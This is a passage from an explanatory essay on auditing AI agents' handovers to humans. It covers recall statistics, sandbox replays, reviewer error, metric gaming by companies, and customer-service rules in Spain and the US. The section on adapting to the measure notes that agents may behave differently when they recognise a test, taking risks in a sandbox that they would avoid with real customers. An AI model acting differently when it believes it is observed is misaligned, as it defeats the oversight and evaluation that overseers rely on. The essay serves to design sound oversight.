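In the example with 1,000 tasks, Agent A escalated 100 and completed 900 alone. Suppose reviewers audit 200 of the 900 and find 4 misses. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests 18 misses in all. Of A's 100 escalations, 80 were needed, so

recall = 80 ÷ (80 + 18) = 82%.

The sample contained only four misses, and by chance it could easily have contained two or eight. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 5 to 45 misses, which puts A's recall between 64% and 94%. (The interval is slightly too wide because it ignores that the reviewers have already checked over a fifth of the cases.) Finding no misses in an audit would not rule them out either. If an agent had missed 12 of the 900, a sample of 200 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

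The same audit would easily distinguish A from Agent B, which also escalated 10% of its tasks but chose them no better than chance. Reviewers would expect to find about 20 misses in 200 of B's cases, which would give B a recall of 10%, with an interval from 7% to 15%. That interval is far from A's.

The precision of the recall estimate depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers find, not on the share of cases they read. If a much busier agent had A's error pattern, an audit that found 16 misses in 800 cases would narrow the interval for its recall to about 73% to 89%, whether the agent had handled ten thousand cases or a million.

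A purely random sample wastes effort on harmless cases. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls appeared irreversible, so 200 randomly chosen actions would include about one or two. Reviewers should audit a larger share of the dangerous cases, then correct for the oversampling.

Suppose 50 of A's 900 unescalated cases could have caused serious harm. Reviewers check all 50 and find 6 misses, then check a sample of 150 of the 850 routine cases and find 3 more. Each sampled routine case represents 850 ÷ 150, or about 5.7 cases, so the estimated total is 6 + 3 × 5.7, or about 23 misses. Treating all 200 reviewed cases as a simple random sample would give an estimate of about 40.

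This design also measures recall on high-stakes cases, which matter most, without sampling error. If A had correctly escalated 14 other high-stakes cases, its recall on high-stakes cases would be 14 out of 20, or 70%. That shortfall would not be visible from the overall figure of about 80%.

### Replaying escalated tasks

The calculation of A's recall assumed that 80 of its 100 escalations were needed. To check this, engineers can copy the agent's files, messages and databases as they were when it asked for help, put the copy in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), and have the agent continue alone. If it would probably have finished the job correctly, the escalation was not needed.

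Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator, and a coding task is easier to reproduce than a street. KC and Budathoki restarted coding agents from saved files in their study of handoffs. Engineers can run the task several times and compare the agent's success rate with the threshold for asking. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should ask when its chance of success is below 75%. An agent that succeeds in six of ten replays was therefore probably right to ask, even though it would more likely than not have succeeded. Ten runs can't settle close cases, because an agent with exactly a 75% chance would succeed at least nine times in about a quarter of such tests.

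Customers and live services are harder to copy. A simulated customer may not react to a wrong refund as the real one would have, just as simulated pedestrians and drivers may not behave like real ones in a replayed takeover. Replay also can't show what a user would have preferred, so the report should separately count questions about preferences, such as whether the user wanted a bar chart or a table.

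### Cost, privacy and unreliable auditors

Auditing can take more effort than it saves. If reviewing a case takes as much effort as answering an escalation, checking 200 cases adds 200 points, while Agent A's escalations and errors on all 1,000 tasks total only 180. But the sample doesn't need to grow with the workload. For an agent with 100,000 similar tasks, the same audit would add about 1% to a total of 18,000 points.

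*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) gives some reason to expect that heavy checking can be worth the money. In its simulations of 432 situations, the cheapest software teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, because bugs that reached users were the largest cost. The simulations used assumed prices and error rates, and they concern bugs rather than escalations.

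Privacy limits who can read the agent's records. An auditor may need to see a customer's bank details or a company's unreleased code, and removing them may also remove the reason the agent should have stopped. Anthropic's researchers had Claude sort conversations that they could not inspect themselves. Auditors could also work on the company's own systems and take away only the counts. Restricting the audit to users who consent would be simpler, but those users may not be typical.

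Auditors also make mistakes, and when misses are rare, false alarms matter more than one might expect. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound cases, they will flag about 4 in a sample of 200 from an agent that missed nothing, which is exactly the result for Agent A. A company can measure its reviewers by slipping in cases with known answers. If they catch a share s of real misses and wrongly flag a share f of sound cases, then

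true miss rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f).

If s is 80% and f is 1%, A's 2% becomes 1.3%, or about 11 misses instead of 18. Having a second reviewer check every flagged case would lower f with little extra work. But DelegationBench's annotators often disagreed, so some disputes will come from the definition rather than carelessness.

AI reviewers can read far more cases than people can. Zendesk has a language model read conversations that the agent handled alone, once the customer has gone 72 hours without following up, and decide whether the agent satisfied the request. In its Business Wire announcement, Zendesk describes this check on the resolutions it charges for as independent because a separate model performs it, but that model belongs to Zendesk too. The model judges the text of the conversation, so it could approve one in which the agent confidently promised a refund that never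 arrived. Under Zendesk's new formula, a conversation that fails the check still counts towards the automated resolution rate as "contained". A human audit of a few hundred conversations, checked against refund records, would show how often the model is wrong.

### Agents and companies that adapt to the measure

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, models that believed they were in an exercise explained away evidence that the systems were real. An agent that recognises a sandbox could take risks there that it would avoid with a real customer, which would make its real escalations look unnecessary. Auditing finished work avoids this problem because the agent can't know in advance which cases reviewers will pick. Companies should therefore use audits to find missed handovers and sandbox replays only to find unnecessary ones.

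Companies will adapt too. Escalating more can raise a company's recall but would lower its precision, so the report needs both. A company can also label a dangerous task routine to keep it out of the heavily audited group, or move difficult tasks to a product that the report doesn't cover, much as customers' takeovers in Tesla's cars stayed out of California's record. An outsider should therefore draw the sample from complete system logs instead of a list that the company has prepared. Such a list can also be incomplete by accident, as when Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts left out the set that contained the fourth incident.

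### Who should see the figures

Public comparisons of agents can be mostly about features. For example, the Claude Code entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists which actions need the user's approval and notes that the user can stop the agent at any time. It gives no rates of escalation or interruption, so a buyer can't tell how often anyone uses these controls. Adding an escalation rate alone would invite the kind of rankings journalists made from disengagements. Fair public rankings need a shared set of tasks, as in HiL-Bench.

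A company could give a regulator much more detail in confidence, including individual cases. But the regulator would depend on the company's honesty, and Cruise's written report on its 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The public would also have nothing to check. An independent auditor can compare the figures with the underlying records without publishing customers' data or the company's code, although an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

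These forms work best together. The company would publish its definitions, counts and margins of error, an auditor would confirm them from the raw cases, and a regulator would promptly receive an account of any missed handover that caused serious harm.

Spain already requires part of this for customer service. *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026). They may not rely on automated answering alone. Callers who ask for a person must on average get one within three minutes at least 95% of the time (Clifford Chance, *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)*, 2026). Companies must also pay for a yearly audit of whether their published measurements of service quality are reliable and accurate (the hotel association Ashotel, 2026).

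American proposals have concentrated on access to a person. AB 1609, which the California Assembly passed in May 2026, would require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within fifteen minutes of a request (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). The proposed federal Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to disclose their use of AI and offer a transfer to a person on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline.

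All of these access rules take effect when a customer asks for a person. A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask, so a company could meet the three-minute target on every call while its agent kept failing to escalate the cases that most needed a person.
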